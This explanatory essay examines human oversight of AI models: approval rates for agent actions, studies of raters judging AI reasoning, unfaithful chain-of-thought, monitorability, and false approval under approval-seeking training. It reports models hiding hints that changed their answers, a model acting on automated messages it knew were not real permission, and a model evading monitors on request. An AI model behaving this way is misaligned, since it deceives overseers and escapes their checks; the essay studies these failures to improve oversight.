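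A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this has happened. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user refuses 18 of the harmful ones and, out of caution, 10 of the harmless ones, and so approves 97.2% of the requests. Another user who refuses 28 requests at random, without reading any of them, has the same approval rate but probably stops at most one harmful action.

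The approval rate also depends on the agent and the software. A better agent makes fewer harmful requests, so a careful user approves a larger share of its requests. The rate rises further, whatever the user's habits, if the software asks permission for trivial actions such as listing the files in a folder.

A developer could check whether users are paying attention by planting harmful requests in a safe test environment and counting how many users refuse them. Comparing refusal rates at the start and end of a working day would show whether fatigue matters. The developer could also measure response times, since nobody can read a long command and its explanation in half a second.

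Even approving without reading can be reasonable. If it takes ten seconds to read each request, reading all 1,000 takes nearly three hours, or more than eight minutes for each harmful one. This is worthwhile if a harmful request would delete the only copy of a company's accounts, but not if it would misname a file that the user could easily rename. The approval then reflects the likely harm from a mistake, and isn't evidence of whether the agent gave good reasons for the action.

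## Does skill with reasons predict good judgement better than knowledge of facts?

A developer can choose raters by testing how much they know about a subject or how well they judge arguments, and can compare AI models by their exam scores or by the quality of the reasons they give. For raters, the evidence leans towards testing knowledge, because people who know little about a subject often can't tell whether an argument's premises are true. For models, good reasons seem to be a sign of sound judgement beyond what exam scores show, but most of the evidence is about whether models agree with people rather than whether they are right.

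Knowledge of facts and skill with reasons usually occur together. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) counts people as experts only if they have both a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. To learn which better predicts good judgement, researchers need people or models that have a lot of one and little of the other.

### Judging experts by how they argue

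Goldman's paper is about a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree. Suppose one doctor says a patient's swollen calf is caused by a clot and another says it is caused by a ruptured cyst. The patient might follow both arguments and see which conclusion the evidence supports. If the arguments are too technical, the patient can still watch how the doctors argue. If one answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, the patient might infer that the first doctor knows more, and believe that doctor without having understood the argument. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification.

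Following the argument requires some knowledge that a novice lacks. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising" because training gives experts such an advantage. The patient can see that a long flight suggests a clot only after learning that long flights can cause clots, and may have learned this from the same doctor whose claim they are trying to judge.

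Goldman himself warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A novice may also be unable to tell whether a reply answers an objection or only sounds as if it does.

The inference is even weaker when the expert is an AI. A person usually has to study for years before they can fluently answer hard questions about blood clots, so their fluency is some evidence that they studied. A language model can fluently defend a wrong answer, and researchers ask it to do so in consultancy experiments.

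In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that finding the real expert would help much. He says that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This may be a fair warning about forecasts, but it doesn't apply to a translation from Lojban, because a Lojban speaker knows what the words mean and a novice doesn't.

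Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence that a novice can use: whether other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. An AI model's exam score is evidence of the last kind. A novice can use the score without following any argument, but only if somebody had an answer key, and developers most need human raters for questions where nobody has an answer key.

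### Is it easier to judge reasoning than to produce it?

Raters who know less than a model could still supervise it if judging an argument were easier than producing one. Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check. Similarly, engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but users can quickly see whether it works.

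John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that non-experts can rely on this much less than people suppose. In the discussion of his post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that the intellectual work non-experts manage to outsource is usually fairly standard, and that other experts can tell when someone does it badly. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work.

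One commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that this proves too much. No single person could design an iPhone or a modern plane, yet companies delegate such work all the time and the products mostly work. Another commenter added the examples of the Moon landing and the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Both took great expertise, but anyone could see the astronauts land, and an ordinary clinical trial could show that the vaccines worked.

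But these are examples of checking results. Television viewers in 1969 didn't have to judge any arguments about the rocket's design. A rater who has only an AI's reasons is more like someone who must approve the design before the launch. Wentworth's own example is closer to the rater's position. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he couldn't program, so he had no good way of picking a competent developer.

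In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. On his reading, Christiano thinks they are, and that people can therefore safely hand a lot of alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his house are worse than they should be, in ways he never noticed because he didn't know what to look for. He thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy verification is.

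His critics had two good replies. One is that a buyer doesn't need to find the best kettle, only one worth the money. Likewise, a rater doesn't need to find every flaw in a reply about a swollen calf to decide whether "a clot" is right. The other is that an output nobody can follow isn't very dangerous, because a careful reviewer will reject it or ask for a simpler one. The danger comes from outputs that the reviewer has misjudged but feels sure about. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because AI answers and explanations have often made people more confident without making them more accurate.

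Philosophy is a harder case because there is usually no result to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, and on that basis proposes an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, even when the philosophers disagree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems, which would then grade their successors, and so on.

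The essay's example for its premise is that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. This is probably true, but most readers of Parfit have also heard that other philosophers admire him, so they aren't judging by his arguments alone. One reader, commenting on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, wrote that the premise was "not at all obvious to me". Another post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares AI philosophy with AI-generated pictures. Everybody could see when image models drew hands badly, so developers knew whether a fix had worked, but nobody understands as clearly what makes philosophy good.

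Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might fail, because at some level a system may no longer be better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might also reason equally well and never agree, in which case grading their reasoning wouldn't show which was right.

The essay gives a more hopeful assessment of a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman, which relies on track records instead. Developers would build several AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust that system on philosophy. The plan assumes that habits which lead to true beliefs about checkable matters also work elsewhere, which may not be true in ethics. A commenter suggested also asking whether each system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. That would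 bring back the problem of judging reasons, but it would also give developers a second source of evidence.

The earlier experiments with mazes, LSAT questions and Lojban suggest that judging an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not for others. A rater's general skill with arguments may be enough when the material they are given includes the relevant facts, but otherwise the rater has to supply those facts.

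### What did the successful participants already know?

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants questioned an unreliable assistant and then chose one of four answers to each question. The experiment is the best-known success for human oversight, and at first it looked like evidence that people can evaluate a model that knows more than they do.

| | Specialised exam questions | Questions on a long story |
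|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of its 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The participants described sensible ways of testing the assistant. On the exam questions, they learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between questions to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

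Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that this questioning had produced the gains on the exam. Across 399 attempts at exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who reset the conversation at least once also did worse. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

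Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. If K is the share of questions a person knows, and M is the model's accuracy on the remaining ones, this strategy scores

K + (1 − K) × M

By a rough calculation, the assisted participants could have scored about as well as they did without evaluating any of the model's reasons, just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. People alone got 57.2%. If they guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right 57.2% of the time on the rest, this strategy would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%.

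The calculation favours the strategy because it assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that questions that are hard for people are no harder for the model. The transcripts also don't prove that people used the strategy. People would ask more about hard questions and still be more likely to get them wrong, so longer conversations would go with lower accuracy even if the questioning helped. But a simple division of labour between people and the model is enough to explain the result, so the scores can't show that people were good at judging the model's arguments.

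Knowing the limits of your own knowledge helps you supervise a model only while you know things that the model doesn't. If the model already got right every question that the person knew, its accuracy on the others would be 25%, no better than guessing, and the strategy would score 57.2%, the same as the model alone. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues expect the human advantage to shrink in this way as models improve.

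On the story questions, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the amount of conversation and accuracy. They point out that people with five minutes for a 5,000-word story couldn't simply answer from what they knew. Participants asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, or searched the story for an unusual phrase from its reply, such as "radium gun". This looks much more like checking reasons, and it worked because participants had the story to check against.

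Bowman and colleagues excluded two people who, working alone, did better than the average participant who had the model's help. One got 84% of the exam questions right and the other got 89% of the story questions right. The paper describes them as unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading. Each was the best of five people in their group, so luck may have raised their scores, but both had better access to the facts, one by remembering them and the other by reading the story quickly.

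### Reasons and accuracy in people

Two experiments described earlier support different answers. In Benk and Miller's study, people who knew more about the task tended to judge better, while in Shaw and Nave's, better reasoners were less swayed by a chatbot. But neither team set out to compare knowledge with reasoning skill, and Shaw and Nave used puzzles, such as the one about a bat and a ball, that need no specialist facts.

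Forecasting allows a closer comparison, because forecasters often write down their reasons and researchers can later check the forecasts against events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who forecast world events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. So did training in probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that political knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

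In a 2022 paper on the thinking patterns of top forecasters, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse what forecasters of widely varying skill had written. The best forecasters weighed conflicting considerations more often and made more use of comparison classes, meaning they asked how similar cases had turned out. For example, someone forecasting whether a government will fall might first look up how often such governments fall within a year.

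In a smaller 2023 study, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 25 people with relevant expertise to predict whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and to give their reasons. People who drew on a wider range of reasons made more accurate predictions, and there was some sign that people with better statistical literacy did too. This is close to the comparison we want because both measures came from the same people, but 25 people are far too few to show which measure predicted accuracy better.

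These studies suggest that the quality of someone's written reasons helps predict whether they are right, but they don't show that a rater reading those reasons can tell who is right. Software counted the features in Karvetski's study, and a person who reads the same text may pay more attention to its style. The studies also looked at people who wrote their reasons mainly to support their own forecasts. A developer could easily train a language model to mention comparison classes and opposing considerations in every reply, and these features would then no longer distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

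### Do good reasons show that a model judges well?

A model can score well by using shortcuts that fail on new questions, so its reasons might show something that its score doesn't. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 models used as raters. Each model was given pairs of replies that human experts had already compared. It picked the better reply and listed its five main reasons, and the researchers checked how many of the experts' reasons were on the list.

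They had GPT-5 split each expert's written explanation into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven points. Another language model then matched those points with the tested model's reasons, using each reason only once so that one vague remark couldn't match several points. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that its reasons matched.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with the instruction "count limit 100". Both models correctly chose reply B. The experts had preferred it partly because reply A never mentioned the name and ran over 100 characters. o3 identified both problems. o3-mini favoured B for its emojis and for describing its adverts as "Under 100 Characters",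 but didn't check their length, so it would presumably have given the same reasons if the description had been false.

That illustrates how a right choice can rest on a bad reason. The average scores are harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues measured agreement with experts both times. A model would get no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts had missed. Even the best models found only about 40% of the experts' points, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from bad judgement and how much from reasonable disagreement about which five reasons to list. o3-mini's choice may also have rested on better reasons than the ones it wrote down.

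A further experiment gives better evidence that the reasons matter. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge pairs of replies in two ways. One reward depended only on the choice. The other was

reward = match with the experts' reasons × correctness of the choice

so a model that chose correctly for unrelated reasons earned nothing. Training on choices alone made the models' reasons drift away from the experts', and rationale consistency ended at about 25%, compared with 37% under the combined reward. The models trained on reasons also chose better on two other tests, by 3 percentage points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is particularly relevant because its pairs contain one objectively correct reply and one incorrect one.

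So learning to give the experts' reasons apparently helped the models answer new questions correctly. But reasons may simply contain more information than a one-word verdict, and any extra detail from the experts might have helped as much. It would be reasonable for a buyer choosing between two finished models with equal exam scores to pick the one with better reasons, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the right choice, because it compared training methods.

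### When there is no right answer to check

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tried to grade reasons on questions with no agreed answer. They gave nine leading models 200 moral dilemmas and tested how well each model could defend its verdict.

A language model first identified the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. Each type has standard critical questions. For an appeal to consequences, one question is how likely those consequences are. The model under test answered the questions, and two language models scored this defence on whether its claims were believable, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave enough reason for the conclusion. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also among the models tested, so it sometimes scored its own answers. The two judges agreed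 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the remaining cases.

The models mostly defended themselves well. GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1% of its defences, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 54.8%. Most failures concerned whether the reasons were sufficient, and the weaker defences contained more words like "might" and "could". Claude's higher failure rate doesn't mean that its moral judgement is worse, because the scoring doesn't measure whether a model was right to narrow its claim, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a doctor might improve a diagnosis by weakening it, saying under questioning that a clot is likely but that only a scan could rule out a cyst.

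The ranking also depends on how one adds up the scores. Claude had an average quality of 0.79 out of 1, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed in only 4.3% of its defences.

For the eight models with readable reasoning, the team tested the reasoning trace and the stated justification separately. Defences of the trace scored higher on nearly every criterion, but never by more than 0.04 on average. Part of this gap may be because models could see both texts when defending the trace, but only the justification when defending the justification. Each model's justification used a different type of argument from its trace on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and appeals to consequences were about twice as common in justifications. One language model classified all the arguments, so some of these differences could come from inconsistent classification. If the differences are real, someone who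 grades only the justification may be grading an argument that the model didn't mainly rely on in its trace.

The most relevant finding comes from separate tests that Henselmans and colleagues mention. The same models that defended moral verdicts well failed to keep their verdicts coherent when they had to act as agents, so skill at defending a judgement evidently doesn't guarantee that the judgement is stable.

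People's opinions of a model's moral reasoning don't show whether its judgement is good. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. The study measured participants' approval and had no independent standard for whether the advice was correct, so they would have given the same ratings to bad advice that they found equally persuasive.

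### How to compare the two directly

None of these studies measures raters' knowledge and their skill with reasons separately and then tests which better predicts whether they catch an AI's mistakes. Such an experiment wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could give a few hundred people with varied backgrounds one test of medical facts and another that asks them to find flaws in arguments about an invented subject. The second test would supply every necessary fact, so that medical knowledge couldn't help.

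The same people would then judge a model's answers to medical questions, with its justifications. Half of the answers would be wrong, and the errors would be ones that the model had made by itself. The researchers would calculate each person's sensitivity, d′, and fit

d′ = a + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × skill with reasons

with both test scores on the same scale, and compare b₁ with b₂.

The two tests would need to be about equally reliable, or the more reliable one would have an advantage simply because it has less measurement error. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. Suppose knowledge and skill with reasons both have a true correlation of 0.5 with sensitivity, but the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.9 and the argument test only 0.5. The researchers would observe correlations of about 0.47 and 0.35, and might wrongly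 conclude that knowledge matters more.

Studies could also sort the model's errors by type. If a reply about the calf cites a guideline that doesn't exist, a rater needs knowledge to spot it. If it argues that the patient took a long flight and therefore can't have a cyst, a good reasoner with no medical training should notice the error. I expect knowledge to predict who catches false premises, and skill with reasons to predict who catches bad inferences. If so, the better predictor would depend on which mistakes the model tends to make.

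Correlations alone wouldn't show what to teach raters, because people who know more medicine may also be more careful or more interested. The researchers could therefore give some participants a short medical course, others the same amount of practice with arguments, and the rest neither, then see which group improves most.

Researchers could use the same approach with models by pairing those with equal exam scores but different rationale consistency, then testing them on new questions with known answers. The models o3 and o3-mini are nearly such a pair. If the model with better reasons in each pair usually made fewer mistakes, its reasons would be evidence of good judgement that the exam score did not measure.

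## Do the stated reasons show how the AI reached its answer?

The stated reasons often don't show how the AI reached its answer. Models regularly leave out something that changed their answer, and people who read a reasoning trace are poor at telling which steps affected later ones. A rater can therefore judge an argument correctly without learning why the model gave its answer.

For example, a doctor may correctly find that the model's three reasons for diagnosing a clot in the swollen calf support that diagnosis. But if the model chose "clot" because it was listed first, she would be wrong to expect an equally good answer when a skin infection is listed first.

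Researchers often treat reasoning traces as explanations anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 244 of them also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical AI papers, 16 did.

### What models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave models prompts with a feature that favoured a particular answer, such as a statement that an expert preferred one option. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared similar cases that differed in this feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned it.

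Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long traces before they answer, but these traces often leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't a sign of honesty. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

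*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. He then used two automatic methods to decide whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In one, a language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

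| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

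The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and rarely changed a model's choice.

For the professor hint, the share of traces that count as candid depends heavily on the definition of candour. Almost every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A word search would count a trace as candid even if the model wrote that a professor favours B, said it would work out the problem for itself, and then arrived at B by a doubtful argument.

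Overall, the single judge found that models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge it more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient. None of these percentages seems safe to quote as the rate at which models hide their reasons, but every model sometimes left out a hint that had decided its answer.

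Models may also mention misleading hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models do the same, their traces will be least likely to show outside help when that help was good.

Readers who see only the final answer and its justification learn even less. In a rough word search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of visible answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint only in its trace. In 0.5% it did so only in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither.

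Young thinks that models suppress the acknowledgement of the hint in their answers. That is possible, but a justification usually gives reasons to accept an answer rather than describing how the model found it. A model may therefore leave out the hint for the same reason it leaves out its false starts. Either way, the rater can't see what changed the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions for plainly illogical steps that the model doesn't admit to. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, but in only 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers asked Claude in a separate conversation to check its own solutions, it flagged all 13 but also raised 40 false alarms, so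 this isn't strong evidence that it could tell the steps were bad.

Some researchers think these tests ask too much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into steps. Any readable account has to leave things out. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but it is less persuasive when the omitted detail changed the answer, since readers would most want to know that detail.

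### Can people tell which steps mattered?

Even if a reasoning trace leaves nothing out, readers may misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace caused a later one.

They defined causation by removal. To find out whether a later sentence depends on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else up to that point, and had the model write the later sentence again. In symbols, sentence t depends on sentence c if

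M(question, all sentences before t) ≠ M(question, all sentences before t except c)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning. A language model rated how similar the versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

One question was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asked how many metres he runs in total. Participants saw the first six sentences of the model's trace, with four of them marked as options:

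- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: The model should first understand the components.

The next sentence in the trace was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the option whose removal would change that sentence. The correct answer was C, the remark about breaking the problem down. Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number, but removing it made no real difference, presumably because the question also gave the length of a sprint.

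The researchers recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who all answered the same 50 questions about reasoning traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. As a hint, participants also saw how the later sentence would begin if the crucial one were missing. The best performers earned a bonus. On average, participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Those who had a scientific background or knew about reasoning traces did no better than the others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

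On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but these popular choices were right only about 40% of the time. That was still better than the average individual's accuracy.

Accuracy also differed widely between the models included in the average. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. So it would be an exaggeration to say that people can't follow any trace, although 37.8% is still low.

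The test has several limitations. All the traces came from 15 grade-school arithmetic problems, which the models solved every time. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, so if two sentences contain the same information, removing either may change nothing, and the test would count neither as a cause. They also had the models always choose the most likely continuation. This ensured that any change came from the removal, but it makes influence look all-or-nothing. Removing a sentence might cut the chance of the original continuation from 95% to 60% without changing the output, while a much smaller shift could change it if two continuations were almost equally likely.

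A more basic limitation is that the test is about why the model wrote a particular sentence at that point, which isn't quite what most raters want to know. The model would probably have concluded that James runs 540 metres even without the remark about breaking the problem down. Someone who picks B has misjudged what prompted the next sentence but may still understand why the answer is 540.

### Which steps changed the answer?

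Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure that is closer to the rater's question. They defined the importance of a step by how much it changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer:

importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance of that answer before it

To estimate these chances, they had small Qwen models finish the solution 50 times from each point in the trace. They called a step consequential if they could be confident that it had raised or lowered the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

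In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote a remark questioning whether it had made a mistake. The two remarks look almost the same, but only one had an effect. It led the model to find a sign error and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of the steps in the main test. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick them out from the text, but didn't test people. Models without special training did badly. The researchers then trained some models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the strongest of them ranked as most important. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers.

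If people show the same pattern, a rater is more likely to find where a model went wrong than to learn how it succeeded. But Du and colleagues warn that the difference may be partly spurious, because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer. That step is easy to recognise even without understanding the reasoning.

A step can also be necessary without being important in this sense. Suppose a model has to add two numbers and would get the sum right every time. Writing down the sum doesn't change its chance of success, although the rest of the solution depends on it. Such steps are common when a problem is easy for the model. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions had any consequential step on grade-school arithmetic than on competition maths. Levy and colleagues used the same collection of grade-school problems, so people might do better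 on traces from harder problems, where more depends on what the model writes.

Du and colleagues also added a biasing hint to 100 moral questions. The share of one small model's traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, because with the hint the model was usually almost certain of its answer before it wrote anything. A trace could mention the hint, and so count as faithful under Young's test, without affecting the answer.

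### Useful without being faithful

A trace may still help people catch errors or misconduct. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) concludes that traces might contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, thinks most safety work doesn't need complete faithfulness. It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of its reasoning. If a task is too hard for the model to do without the trace, the trace will probably reveal something about how the model did it.

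Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a model's behaviour from what it writes or does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. More than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere signed the paper. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the opportunity is fragile because developers could lose readable reasoning traces by changing how they reward models in training, or by adopting designs that do more of the reasoning internally.

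In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, often asked the user for permission to take an action. It sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone were consistent with an honest misunderstanding, but in some cases its trace showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

A trace that describes a plan to break the rules is a good reason to investigate, even if it leaves out much else. But the lack of such a plan in the trace is only weak evidence that the model has none, especially if the model could have done the task without writing one down.

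OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model read Astra's trace, its actions or both, and answer a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint or make some other change, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to determine which method Astra used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to recognise both when the behaviour is present and when it is absent, so it can't score well by flagging everything. These results show what an AI monitor can detect, and a person reading the same traces might miss more.

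On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter traces, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when the traces were longer, but it didn't always close. In tests on destructive actions and on health questions involving a patient's opinion, a change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave an "independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found much the same problem three years earlier.

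Some results were better. On the same health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's, and monitors that saw only actions and answers generally did better with Astra. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to, and OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. It is looking into methods that examine a model's internal activity.

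The most worrying change may be that Astra can do much more without writing a reasoning trace. OpenAI cites the institute's finding that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. The case for monitoring traces depends heavily on models needing to write down their reasoning to do hard tasks, and fewer tasks will require this as models improve.

Changes in design could have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can run the same layers of the network repeatedly to do more computation before writing anything. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design isn't what made Astra better at controlling its traces.

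### When does a rater need faithful reasons?

A reader can check a proof even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. If every line follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true even if the model guessed the result first and wrote the proof afterwards. Readers can check a path through a maze by following it, and a quotation by finding it in the source. A doctor can also judge how well medical reasons support a diagnosis without knowing how the model found them.

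Faithfulness matters when the question is about the model's motives or dispositions. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants differently because of their nationality. The stated reasons for a hundred refusals could all seem sensible, because most applications have some weakness that a model can mention. A better test would be to change the nationality on each application and see whether the decision changes. That works even if the stated reasons are unfaithful, but someone has to suspect nationality first. A reasoning trace that mentions nationality could prompt that suspicion.

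The same distinction applies when users give AI agents permission to act. To approve a single command, a user needs to know what it will do and whether that is acceptable. If the user lets the agent run similar commands without asking, they also need to know how it decides when to use them, and a good explanation of one command is little evidence of that.

In training, a rater's approval can affect the model's later behaviour even if the rater meant to judge only one answer. If the doctor approves the reply about the clot because its reasons are sound, training may make the model more likely to give sound reasons, but also more likely to pick the first option in the list.

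## What happens when models are trained to win human approval?

Training a model to win approval can make approval a weaker sign that an answer is right. A short calculation shows how much weaker. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and b the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they approve. The chance that an approved answer is correct is

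pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, and training raises the share of wrong answers they approve from 30% to 80% without making the model right more often.

| Answers that are correct | False approval rate | Answers that raters approve | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 82% |
| 40% | 30% | 54% | 67% |
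| 40% | 80% | 84% | 43% |

On hard questions, where the model is right 40% of the time, an approved answer is probably right before the model is trained to win approval and probably wrong afterward. The developer sees approval rise from 54% to 84%, which looks like great progress to anyone who doesn't know the correct answers.

### Why training can raise false approval

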